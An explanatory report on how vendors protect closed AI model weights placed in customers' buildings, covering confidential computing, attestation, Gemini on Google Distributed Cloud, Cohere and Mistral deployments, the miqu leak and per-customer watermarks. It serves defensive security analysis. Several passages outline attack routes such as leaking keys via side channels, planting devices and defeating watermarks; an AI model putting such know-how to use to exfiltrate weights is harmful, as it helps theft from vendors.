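# Sealed appliances for closed AI models: what protects the weights inside a customer's building

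## The problem: a secret inside a machine that someone else holds

A sealed appliance is a server, or a rack of servers, that runs a closed AI model in a customer's own facility. The vendor of a closed model sells access to it but does not publish it. The customer can send the model questions and read the answers, but the vendor designs the machine to prevent the customer from copying the model, even though the customer controls the room and can open the case. Some of these machines are air-gapped, meaning that they have no outside network connection, so the vendor cannot monitor them remotely. *What Is Confidential Computing?*, by the chip maker NVIDIA, lists healthcare, finance and the public sector as the main markets for this kind of technology. Organisations in these sectors often hold data that is not allowed to leave the building.

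### What weights are, and why a copy is permanent

The secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's output is good. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines who might steal them and how. It focuses on the weights because they hold the result of every expensive step of training. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished file avoids that expense. The thief still needs a computer to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the file.

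To run the model, the machine has to hold the weights somewhere in readable form, because it calculates with them. To produce each token, the processor turns the text so far into lists of numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer. If the weights were still encrypted, the output would be noise. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against states, names two places where the weights are readable: the compute cores of the accelerator (the specialised processor, usually a graphics processor or GPU, that does the arithmetic) and the accelerator's memory.

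One way around this is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. But the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, rates it low on speed and on the amount of data it can handle in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). In practice, these limits rule it out for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The Consortium adds that the method cannot by itself show that the machine carried out the right calculation.

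A vendor can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because the copy works as well as the original and never needs to contact the vendor again. The thief also escapes any monitoring or usage limits the vendor ran around the model. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. RAND reasoned that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it has no value. A vendor that places sealed appliances containing the same model with a hundred customers therefore has to protect it at every site, because a thief needs to succeed at only one.

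### Three ways to sell a model

Vendors accept this exposure because each of the older ways of supplying a model leaves one side unprotected.

| Way of selling | Where the weights are | What the vendor keeps | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | In data centres that the vendor controls | The weights, and the power to monitor, change or withdraw the model | A contract; prompts and documents travel to the vendor |
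| Published weights | Wherever anyone downloads them | No secret | Its data, and a copy of the model to inspect and alter |
| Closed model on the customer's premises | In the customer's building, encrypted except in use | The weights, for as long as the protection holds | Its data, but no view of the model's insides |

Customers usually reach a closed model over the internet through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests and receive answers. The weights stay with the vendor, although a determined customer can still learn something about the model from its answers, and the customer has to send its data out. If the vendor publishes the weights instead, the customer can run the model privately on its own machines, but the vendor has given the model away. Until 2025, a company that refused to send its data out had little choice but to use published weights. A Gartner analyst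 quoted in TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* said that such companies had been limited to open models such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek.

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for running closed models on customers' premises compares deployment methods in a table, with one entry for what each protects. The API protects the model provider's intellectual property, open weights protect the customer's data privacy, and NVIDIA's own confidential computing protects "both". With confidential computing, the provider delivers the model encrypted, and the machine can decrypt it only after its hardware and software pass a check. The provider does not see the customer's questions or the answers. NVIDIA also says that heavy users get more predictable costs than they do from a metered API.

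The sellers' claim of "both" is true only against certain attackers. The first two rows of the table depend on who has the weights, which anyone can check. The third depends on whether the appliance's protections withstand an attack by someone who has physical possession of it.

### How large the secret is

The size of a model's weights offers little protection inside a customer's building, though it used to count as a partial defence. RAND assumed that the weights of leading models run to terabytes and would keep growing, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

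A model with 400 billion parameters (here, the same as weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes. This size is realistic. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports speed tests on a version of the Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters in an eight-bit format, which is one byte per parameter. A single data-centre drive of 15.36 terabytes has room for 38 copies of the 400-gigabyte model. A network link of 100 gigabits per second can move one copy (3,200 gigabits) in 32 seconds, if the disks can supply the data that fast. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second needs about 53 minutes.

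For data centres under the vendor's control, RAND proposed cables and other hardware so slow that everything leaving the protected area in a year adds up to, say, 5 percent of the size of the weights. For the example model, that is 20 gigabytes a year, or about 5 kilobits per second, so a thief would need twenty years to get the whole file out. RAND's experts argued heatedly over the idea, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. It would do little to protect a sealed appliance, because the customer owns the cables and can walk out with the drive.

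Encryption makes a stolen drive useless unless the attacker also has the key, but the key is much smaller than the weights. RAND noted that many experts think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel (an unintended signal such as power consumption or radio emission) because such channels carry too little data. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, which is small enough to leak this way.

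### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Engineers call data on a drive "at rest", data crossing a network "in transit", and data that a processor is working on "in use". The Consortium described encryption for the first two states as common practice and protection for the third as "the new frontier". Encryption at rest protects the weights from a thief who pulls the drives from an appliance, as long as the key is not stored with them. It does not protect the weights once the machine has loaded them to run the model. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that ordinary computers leave data and models unencrypted and readable by the system's administrators. It ranks theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner as the model provider's biggest risk.

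Protection in use rests on three pieces of technology.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory so that the machine's administrator cannot read it. Under the Consortium's definition, a TEE must provide assurance that unauthorised parties cannot read or change the data in use, or change the running code. Those parties can include the owner of the infrastructure and anyone with physical access to the hardware.

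A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual computer with its own operating system that runs inside a TEE. The physical host's software stays outside the TEE, including the hypervisor, which starts and manages virtual machines. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing extends the protected area from the main processor to the GPU, where nearly all of a large model's computation runs.

Attestation is a report of what hardware and software is running, signed with a key held in the hardware. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines the roles involved in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An "attester" produces the evidence, a "verifier" appraises it, and a "relying party" decides whether to trust the machine. For a sealed appliance, the relying party decides whether to hand over the key to the weights.

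The documents differ on how much of this protection holds against physical attack. The Consortium aims only to make it no longer "economically or logically viable" for a machine's owner to read what is inside the TEE. Its scope includes basic physical attacks, such as extracting data from chilled memory chips and monitoring traffic between chips, but not long, invasive work such as scraping chips or probing them with an electron microscope. NVIDIA offers less protection than this, so a vendor who reads only the Consortium's definition will expect too much. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists side channels and "physical attack" among the things its design does not protect against, without distinguishing basic attacks from sophisticated ones. RAND pointed out in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked physical protection, and Thiergart and colleagues still observe in 2026 that commercial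 threat models exclude physical attacks.

### Four adversaries

Much of the vocabulary for describing people who steal AI models comes from RAND's 2024 study, which sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity". OC1 is one person with some skill, a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. RAND also puts insiders in this class, because defending against them takes a comparable investment. OC4 is a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the resources of a state. OC5 is a thousand people with years to spend, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

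The scale is still in use. RAND's June 2024 revision was minor, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research ideas, reprints the five classes unchanged. It does relabel the matching levels of defence, formerly SL1 to SL5, as WSL1 to WSL5 when the asset is weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026), a paper on openly released models, also cites the five tiers.

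The scale fits sealed appliances poorly because it ranks attackers by the people, time and money they have, and assumes that outside attackers in the lower three classes start with no access to the target, while a customer already has the machine. NVIDIA's division of responsibilities separates the data owner from the platform operator, who runs the physical machine and its host software, and denies both of them the readable weights. In a customer's own building, the same organisation often fills both roles. Sorting adversaries first by what they can access, and for how long, is therefore more useful.

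The mildest case is an administrator with only software access. This person has full control of the host and can copy any file or read any ordinary program's memory, but never touches the hardware. A remote hacker with a stolen administrator password is in the same position. NVIDIA's confidential computing targets this adversary, and its list of blocked attacks begins with a host administrator reading the virtual machine's memory.

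An employee with brief physical access, such as a technician or a cleaner, may have a few minutes alone with the rack, long enough to take a drive or plug something in. For ordinary PCs, RAND found USB sticks that inject keystrokes for $80 and cables with a hidden remote-control chip for $180. It warned that encryption alone does not protect such machines from an attacker who can plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the system. But the employee has to leave the machine working and looking untouched, because the employer may not be involved in the theft.

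That constraint disappears when the adversary is an organisation that owns the machine and has a laboratory. It can take the appliance out of service for months and, if the vendor will sell it a second one, practise on that. It also controls the building's guards and cameras. Apart from the engineering, only the contract and the chance that the vendor finds out hold such a customer back. Estimates vary of how many organisations could carry out such an attack. RAND thought that probably only large organisations that attack hardware at scale would develop the necessary skill. The Consortium had already named "some academic institutions" beside states as attackers who may weigh the costs differently, and a cautious vendor would assume that a good university laboratory is enough.

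The last adversary is a state, at OC4 or OC5. It can work on the chips or tamper with parts before they reach the vendor, and it has the law on its side at home. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign intelligence service that has to steal in secret, and it warns that companies will find protection much harder where such services use state power on their own soil. That warning applies when a ministry buys the appliance, because the state is then the customer. RAND wrote in 2024 that defence at the OC5 level was not yet possible even for an AI company guarding its own premises. Thiergart and colleagues want to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029, with shielded buildings, vetted staff and accelerators that resist tampering better than today's commercial ones. In a ministry, the vendor controls neither the building nor the staff, so it can rely only on the protections it built into the appliance.

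## Gemini in customers' buildings, and similar hardware-locked products

According to TechTarget, Google's Gemini was the first leading closed model that companies could run on their own premises. It does so on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), a form of Google's cloud software for machines outside Google's data centres. GDC comes in a connected version, which keeps a link to Google, and an air-gapped version, which has none. In April 2026 Cirrascale, an American company that rents out computers for AI, began offering Gemini as a single ready-made server. These offerings differ in who owns the machine, who administers it, and how much Google has published about protecting the weights.

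### The connected server

Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for "procuring, deploying, and maintaining" this machine, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. The customer first has to install the server and give Google its service tag (Dell's serial number) and other identifying details, which Google wants partly to set up attestation for the machine. A Google technician then comes to install Gemini.

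There is only one kind of server to buy. Google Cloud certifies a single configuration, and the software runs on nothing else:

- a Dell XE9680 chassis with two 64-core Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors
- eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and 2 terabytes of main memory
- two 960-gigabyte drives for the operating system, two 15.36-terabyte drives for system functions, and six more of that size for the confidential virtual machines (CVMs) that serve Gemini
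- two network adapters, each with two 100-gigabit ports, and a slower one-gigabit adapter
- iDRAC9, Dell's built-in controller for managing the server remotely

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 1,128 gigabytes. The 400-gigabyte example model from the previous section would leave 728 gigabytes free for the text it is processing. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would only just fit. Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models, so outsiders can't tell which ones are too big for the box.

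According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, the purpose of the CVMs and of Intel SGX remote attestation is to protect "model weights and prompt data in use". SGX is Intel's older trusted execution environment, which isolates a single program. Isolating a whole virtual machine requires Intel's newer TDX, which Google's launch announcement names as the technology that GDC supports on the main processor. Intel built TDX's attestation on top of SGX, with a small SGX program signing the report about the virtual machine, so Google most likely means a TDX virtual machine that attests in this way.

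A verifier checking such a report needs certificates from Intel showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor. Google therefore requires the customer to subscribe to Intel's certification service and hand over the access keys for it. Google also requires a constant internet connection, and the CVMs shut down if the link to Google fails for more than 30 minutes. The connection is a nuisance for a customer who wanted isolation, but it is valuable to Google because part of the checking happens outside the building, where the customer can't interfere with it.

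The documentation says less about the GPUs, which hold the weights while the model runs. Google's launch announcement says only that GDC supports NVIDIA's confidential computing. The specification of the connected server mentions CVMs and Intel's attestation but not whether the GPUs always run in their protected mode. It would be strange to leave that mode off, since the CVM alone would then protect the weights only until they reached the GPU. But GDC could support the mode without requiring it, so a buyer who cares about this should ask Google.

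Google's pages also conflict on who maintains the hardware. The overview says the customer does, but the documentation's front page refers to "dedicated Google-managed hardware", and Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* says connected customers will not have to manage the physical machines. The likeliest explanation is that the general descriptions fit other GDC connected products, whose hardware Google does manage. This matters for security because a customer who maintains the server has a routine reason to open it, so an open case is not by itself a sign of an attack.

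The connected server entered public preview, a trial stage open to any customer, on 3 September 2025. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) listed intermittent failures to deploy a model among the known problems. Customers also had to contact Google to disable the service. During the preview, Google manages the start-up of each installation, according to Google Cloud's *Support for Gemini on GDC connected API on Distributed Cloud connected*.

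### The air-gapped racks

A state that buys a sealed appliance is the hardest adversary for a vendor to defend against, and states were among the first customers for the air-gapped version of Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported its general release on 27 August 2025 and named three Singaporean government agencies among the early adopters. One of them, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, said in Google's announcement that it intended to build AI agents for national security work. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini among the services that the US Defense Department has provisionally authorised at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to Secret.

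None of this means these agencies want to steal Gemini, and Google has an obvious reason to trust an allied government more than an anonymous buyer.

Google supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version, which is one of the differences from the connected version described by Sambi (2026) in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google surveys the site, designs the installation and sends the plan to a hardware maker, which ships complete racks to the customer. Google also offers the air-gapped platform on rugged, portable machines for use in the field. Its pricing material refers to hardware subscriptions, so some customers may rent the machines on their premises instead of buying them.

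The customer also has much more control over the software than it has with the connected server. Google says the air-gapped version lets customers "host, control, and manage" the infrastructure directly, which makes the customer, or a contractor it appoints, the platform operator. The racks are also general-purpose, so customers can run their own virtual machines and open models on the same platform as Gemini, whereas Google built the connected server's software only to serve Gemini. A vendor that allows this has to protect the weights from the customer's programs as well as from the administrator.

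Because the racks have no network connection, someone has to download the software on a computer with internet access, copy it to a portable drive and carry the drive to the racks. Google tells customers to check the files against a checksum, a short fingerprint that shows whether they arrived intact but doesn't hide their contents. If the weights are delivered the same way, Google has to encrypt them before sending them.

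The air-gapped version may well be able to run Gemini in CVMs too, since Google's launch announcement says that GDC supports confidential computing on Intel's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs, without separating the two versions. But Google's overview of the air-gapped product does not mention CVMs or attestation. Neither do Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview*, which covers Gemini's uses on the air-gapped platform, and its *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026). None of these three documents explains how a machine with no connection proves its state, or to whom.

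Attestation without a connection is possible in principle, but the customer's site would need a local verifier, loaded in advance with the chip makers' certificates and a list of approved software. The verifier and whatever device holds the key to the weights would then be in the same building as the machine being checked, so Google would have to protect both as carefully as the GPUs.

The encryption that Google documents for the air-gapped version protects the customer's data. Google's white paper on its security describes at least two layers of encryption for this data, with support for keys that the customer manages. It also describes support for hardware security modules, devices that store keys and carry out encryption without revealing them. This arrangement suits the customer's documents because it keeps outsiders away from them, but it would not protect the weights from the customer,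 who could decrypt them. Google may well use separate keys for Gemini, but its published account of customer-managed keys doesn't show that it does.

### The appliance from Cirrascale

Cirrascale announced its offer on 22 April 2026, during Google's annual cloud conference in Las Vegas. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) described a Google-certified Dell machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs and confidential computing. Customers can keep it in their own facility or in one of Cirrascale's data centres. Cirrascale started with a preview and expected general release in June or July.

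Cirrascale takes over work that Google does for the connected server. According to a Network World report reposted by longform.social, Cirrascale receives the machine from Dell, installs GDC and Gemini on it and delivers the result as a service. This suggests that the customer pays to use a machine that Cirrascale owns. The same report says the appliance uses Intel and NVIDIA chips rather than Google's own AI processor, the Tensor Processing Unit. Google therefore has to rely on Intel's and NVIDIA's security features to guard Gemini, and any weakness that researchers find in those features also weakens Gemini's protection.

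The appliance's location matters more here than its brand. If it is in a Cirrascale data centre, the customer never touches it. Cirrascale is then the platform operator, so Google has to guard against Cirrascale's staff rather than the customer's. If the appliance is in the customer's own building, the customer has physical access to it, which this kind of machine has to withstand. Cirrascale advertises both connected and fully air-gapped use.

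The air-gapped claim is hard to reconcile with Google's documentation. A single Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs and confidential computing sounds like the connected product, but Google says that product needs a constant internet connection. Google also says the air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies, whereas Cirrascale gets its machine from Dell. The disconnected appliance may still run the air-gapped software. When Google Cloud first announced Gemini on GDC in April 2025, it said that the platform scaled from one server to hundreds of racks and that customers could buy the systems through other channels. Alternatively, Google may have a separate arrangement with Cirrascale. Either way, the disconnected appliance needs a way to check itself without a live link to Google, and Google's instructions for the connected server do not describe one.

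Cirrascale makes two stronger claims in its publicity: that the model is stored only in volatile memory, and that the machine disables itself if someone tampers with it. Both depend on details of the storage and enclosure, which this report covers later.

### Whether customers get the full Gemini

Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, said in the VentureBeat interview that customers get the full Gemini. Google's documentation for the connected server lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a line that is faster and cheaper than Pro but less capable. On that server the model accepts 128,000 tokens of text at a time, compared with about a million over the internet.

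Driggers may have meant that Google does not cut down the weights of whichever model it installs, which would be consistent with the list. A customer could have the complete Gemini 2.5 Flash and still be unable to give it as much text as a cloud customer can, because the text also takes up GPU memory. If "full" means everything that Google sells over the internet, the documentation for the connected server contradicts the claim.

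That list is probably incomplete. In April 2026 Sambi announced that "the latest Gemini Flash models" were available in preview to connected customers, who could therefore apparently get newer models than the one in the documentation, though the announcement covered only the Flash line. The preview ran on servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which are newer than the H200s in the certified configuration. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* had promised Gemini on a Blackwell server, the XE9780, for the second half of 2025, with one licence fee per server.

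The air-gapped version has offered a wider range of models. It started with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its limit was 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the connected server's, according to Google's September 2025 overview. The Defense Department list of April 2026 includes Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash, without version numbers, and a small model called Gemini Flash-8B. If "8B" means eight billion parameters, as it usually does in model names, the weights take up about 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. They would fit on a cheap USB stick, and copying them over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection would take about a minute.

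In late October 2026, Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported that the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash had become generally available to air-gapped customers, as had servers with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. Two days earlier, Google had introduced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*). The newest model Google had announced for air-gapped sites was therefore a generation behind its flagship and came from the cheaper Flash line.

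This gap limits what a thief could gain. Someone who broke into an air-gapped rack that autumn would probably have found a model that Google had already surpassed. Google has not said that it holds models back for this reason, and the delay may simply reflect the work of adapting and testing them for other companies' hardware. A stolen Gemini Pro would still be a serious loss, but a vendor can limit its losses by choosing which model to place in a customer's building, even if all the hardware's protections fail.

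### Weights on site, or only an interface

Some products that vendors describe as on-premises keep the weights outside the customer's building. TechTarget reported in 2025 that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service let customers place its cloud interfaces closer to their data but had no on-premises version of the models. In that arrangement, the local equipment contains no model and passes requests on to Microsoft. According to the same report, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported on-premises use of its latest models at the time.

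If a machine keeps answering after the buyer disconnects it from the network, it must have the weights. If it stops, it may still have them, since Google's connected server holds the model but shuts down without its link.

OpenAI had already agreed to one exception that was not a product for general sale. In January 2025 it announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with NVIDIA chips at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories were to share the supercomputer. The weights would run on a government machine at one of the most closely guarded sites in the country. Guards and security clearances give considerable protection against outsiders and disloyal employees but none against the laboratory itself, so OpenAI had to trust its customer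 in a way that a company selling to anyone can't.

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, takes an approach closer to Google's, offering its models on Dell servers with NVIDIA confidential computing. Its weights depend on the same NVIDIA protections, which don't cover physical attacks.

Google also plans to let other companies run Gemini on its behalf. Google Cloud Dedicated is a separate cloud that local partners operate, mainly for European customers who do not want an American company in control. Google announced in November 2026 that it would bring Gemini there but gave no date, according to the Taiwanese news report *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026). A local operator can keep the system running for 12 months without a connection to Google and can refuse updates.

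Both powers reassure a European ministry that worries about being cut off, but they are a concern for anyone guarding the weights. Google could have no view of the machine for a year, and an operator who can refuse updates can keep a version with a known security flaw. Google will let customers or partners keep the root encryption keys outside its infrastructure, but it describes this as a way for customers to control access to their own data.

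In the table, "keys" means the keys to the model's weights, not those to the customer's data.

| Product | Owner of the machine | Administrator of the software | Holder of the keys | Protection that the vendor describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected server | Customer | Google | Probably Google, which checks the attestation | CVMs, and attestation over a constant connection |
| Gemini, air-gapped racks | Google supplies them; customers may buy or rent | Customer or its contractor | Unstated | Confidential computing "supported" on GDC in general; no published account of offline attestation |
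| Gemini, Cirrascale appliance | Apparently Cirrascale | Cirrascale installs it and provides it as a service | Unstated | Confidential computing; claims about volatile memory and self-disabling |
| Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated (planned) | Unstated | Local partner | Unstated | External keys for customer data |
| OpenAI model at Los Alamos | US government laboratory | Unstated | Unstated | None specific to the weights; the site has its own security |

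## Cohere and Mistral: closed models delivered as software to the customer's own servers

Google ties Gemini to particular machines, but Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, and its French competitor Mistral offer models as software for servers that the customer chooses and runs. The customer administers these servers, which are not sealed appliances, and neither company's public documentation describes a technical barrier between the administrator and the weights. A barrier may still exist, but judging by the published evidence, both companies rely mainly on contracts to protect the weights. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a model online, which suggests that a contract may not be enough to prevent a leak.

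### A Cohere private deployment, step by step

Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* describes an arrangement in which the customer manages the infrastructure with Cohere's guidance. For servers on the customer's own premises, Cohere promises "full control over both your data and the AI system". Customers can also use a private section of a cloud provider's data centre.

The customer first buys or rents the hardware. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, the company tells each customer which GPUs it needs, how many, how to connect them and which driver versions to install. There is no single certified machine, whereas Google's connected server has one.

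Cohere then sends a licence key and a list of containers. A container is a package holding a program and everything the program needs to run. It keeps programs on one machine from interfering with each other, but unlike a TEE it hides nothing from the machine's administrator. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* explains how to download the containers from an online registry, with the licence ID serving as both username and password. The customer has to open its firewall for the download. After that, Cohere tells customers, they can "re-tag and replicate this image anywhere you want", including on an air-gapped site. (An image is the stored form of a container.)

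This login is the only licence check that Cohere documents. The commands for starting a model take no licence key, and programs that use the model send a blank value where a cloud customer would send an API key, according to Cohere's *Private Deployment Usage*. An air-gapped server couldn't contact Cohere to check whether the licence was still valid. The software may contain an expiry date, but Cohere doesn't mention one.

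To load the model, the customer starts the container and assigns it GPUs. Cohere's example for its Embed model allows five to ten seconds for this. The weights are almost certainly inside the image, which is several gigabytes or more, although Cohere does not say so outright. The commands attach no other storage, and the customer can carry the same image to a site with no connection.

None of these documents mentions encrypting the weights on disk or a key for decrypting them. If Cohere does encrypt them, a container that starts offline with no key supplied from outside would have to include the key, so the administrator who holds the container would also hold the key. Cohere could avoid this with special hardware or a separate key server, but the documented commands use neither.

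Cohere's instructions don't cover updates. Presumably Cohere announces a new image and the customer downloads it the same way. The old image would stay on the customer's disks until the customer deleted it, so Cohere couldn't take back an old version, though it could stop supplying new ones.

### What a Mistral licence delivers

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a server running a Mistral model often has no secret weights to protect. According to Mistral's *Deployment*, customers can run these open models on their own hardware, while the commercial models are available through cloud providers or Mistral Compute, its own computing service. Taken alone, this would mean that Mistral's closed models never run on a customer's own servers.

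However, Mistral most likely does place closed models on customers' servers, by individual agreement. In *Additional Terms for Use of Mistral AI Products on Customer Infrastructure*, in force since 25 March 2026, Mistral (2026) requires customers to report any suspected unauthorised access to its products "or their weights". That clause would have little purpose if the weights on customers' machines were all public. In *Self-Deployment*, Mistral also invites businesses to ask about a self-hosted version of AI Studio, its platform for building on its models.

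It's hard to tell which models those are in 2026, because Mistral's deployment documentation doesn't name them. One candidate is OCR 4.1, which extracts text from scanned documents. Mistral labels it "Premier" on its website, while the general-purpose models listed with it carry open licences. But the label doesn't show whether customers can run the model on their own servers.

Mistral has a research licence for published weights that forbids commercial use, even an employee's trial of the model for a possible product. A company that wants to use the model commercially must request another licence. That licence only grants permission, since the company can already download the files. For an unpublished model, Mistral must also supply the files. Mistral's *AI Studio* refers to "raw model weights" for self-deployment, and Mistral recommends running its models with vLLM, an open-source program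 that normally loads unencrypted files. Mistral's public instructions don't mention encrypting the weights or a key that Mistral keeps.

Mistral has to rely on its contract instead. If the licence limits usage, the customer counts its own usage and reports the total every quarter. Mistral can audit the customer once a year, during the contract and for a year afterwards, with access to its premises and computers. If Mistral finds unauthorised copies in an audit, it can charge for them or order the customer to destroy them. After a leak, the customer has to notify Mistral immediately and pay for the steps that Mistral reasonably requests.

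These terms give an honest company good reasons to be careful, but they protect much less against a dishonest one, because Mistral must give ten business days' notice of an audit and the company could hide a drive in a few minutes.

### The miqu leak

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on the message board 4chan that day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, the upload page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and the model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model,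 in most early community tests. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked miqu-1-70b on purpose, because the company tended to release models without announcing them.

A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the main training in September 2023, on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model, so the leaked model was about four months old. Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly".

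Mistral did not demand the model's removal. Mensch proposed an edit to the upload page with the comment "Might consider attribution". The file history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* shows that the uploader accepted the edit and that the files were still available about a year later. A takedown would probably have failed. When one user asked for the model's removal in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent.

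Mensch also said the leaked copy was "quantised", meaning it stored each weight with fewer bits than the original. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The three leaked files were 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, and the largest works out at about 5.6 bits per weight. Mensch did not make clear whether Mistral had supplied the model in this form or the employee had compressed it.

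Lower precision kept the exact original from the public but did little to stop people from using the model. A user called 152334H converted the leaked five-bit version back into a 16-bit format that standard tools accept, according to *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ*. The conversion could not restore the lost detail, but it made the model easier to modify. Another developer trained it further to make *Senku 70B Full GGUF* and reported an EQ-Bench score of 84.89. Someone elseStacked three overlapping blocks of the model's layers to make the larger *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, and recommended Mistral's newer official models in the credits.

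Compression also makes a model easier to steal. The largest leaked file would take about six and a half minutes to copy over a one-gigabit office connection, compared with 19 minutes for the 16-bit original.

### Tracing a leak with a watermark

The leaked copy also had a watermark, a hidden pattern that the vendor can recognise later. If every copy has the same watermark, it can show only whose model it is. To find out which customer leaked the model, the vendor has to put a different pattern in each customer's copy.

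One simple method is to change some of the weights slightly. If their original values are *w*, customer *i* receives *w* + *εsᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is a secret pattern, a long random list of +1s and −1s, and *ε* is too small to affect the answers noticeably. When a copy leaks, the vendor subtracts *w*, multiplies the remainder by each customer's pattern, weight by weight, and takes the average for each customer. The average is near *ε* for the customer whose copy leaked and near zero for everyone else, because their pluses and minuses roughly cancel.

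This kind of watermark can survive compression. Suppose that rounding the weights adds random errors 100 times as large as *ε*, and that the pattern covers a million weights. Averaging divides the typical error by 1,000, the square root of a million, which leaves noise of 0.1*ε*, a tenth of the signal. Deliberate tampering is a bigger threat. A thief can retrain the model or rearrange its weights, and two customers who compare their copies can see where they differ and blur both patterns.

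Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or say whether it had identified the leaker. He knew within days that the copy came from a customer's employee, which would fit a watermark unique to that customer, but the customer may have told Mistral about the leak. A watermark for each customer would have identified only the company, which would then have had to find the employee itself.

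The watermark did not stop the leak. It might deter a customer that expects Mistral to find a leaked copy, but a thief who never publishes the file has much less to fear. A state, for example, could run the stolen model on its own computers for years without giving Mistral anything to examine.

### Model Vault, where Cohere runs the machines

Cohere also sells Model Vault, a service that keeps the weights off the customer's servers. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* describes machines that Cohere manages and reserves for one customer, who sends requests over an API. Cohere's *Model Vault with North* explains that a customer can run North, Cohere's application for AI agents, in its own environment and send only the model requests to the vault. This may look like an on-premises system to employees, although the model runs on the machines Cohere manages.

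The standard vault encrypts customers' data in transit and at rest. An encrypted version, still in beta, adds CVMs, GPU confidential computing and attestation. A sealed appliance needs the same technologies, but Cohere uses them to protect the customer's data rather than its own weights. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software checks an attestation of the vault, then encrypts the prompt with a public key whose private counterpart exists only inside attested machines. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere itself among the parties that the customer does not have to trust.

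Neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read the prompts and answers if the design works. Cohere says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that it would have no readable text to hand over if someone tried to compel it to disclose a customer's conversations. It can still see which model the customer uses, when, and how much data passes through. Side channels and attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware remain a risk.

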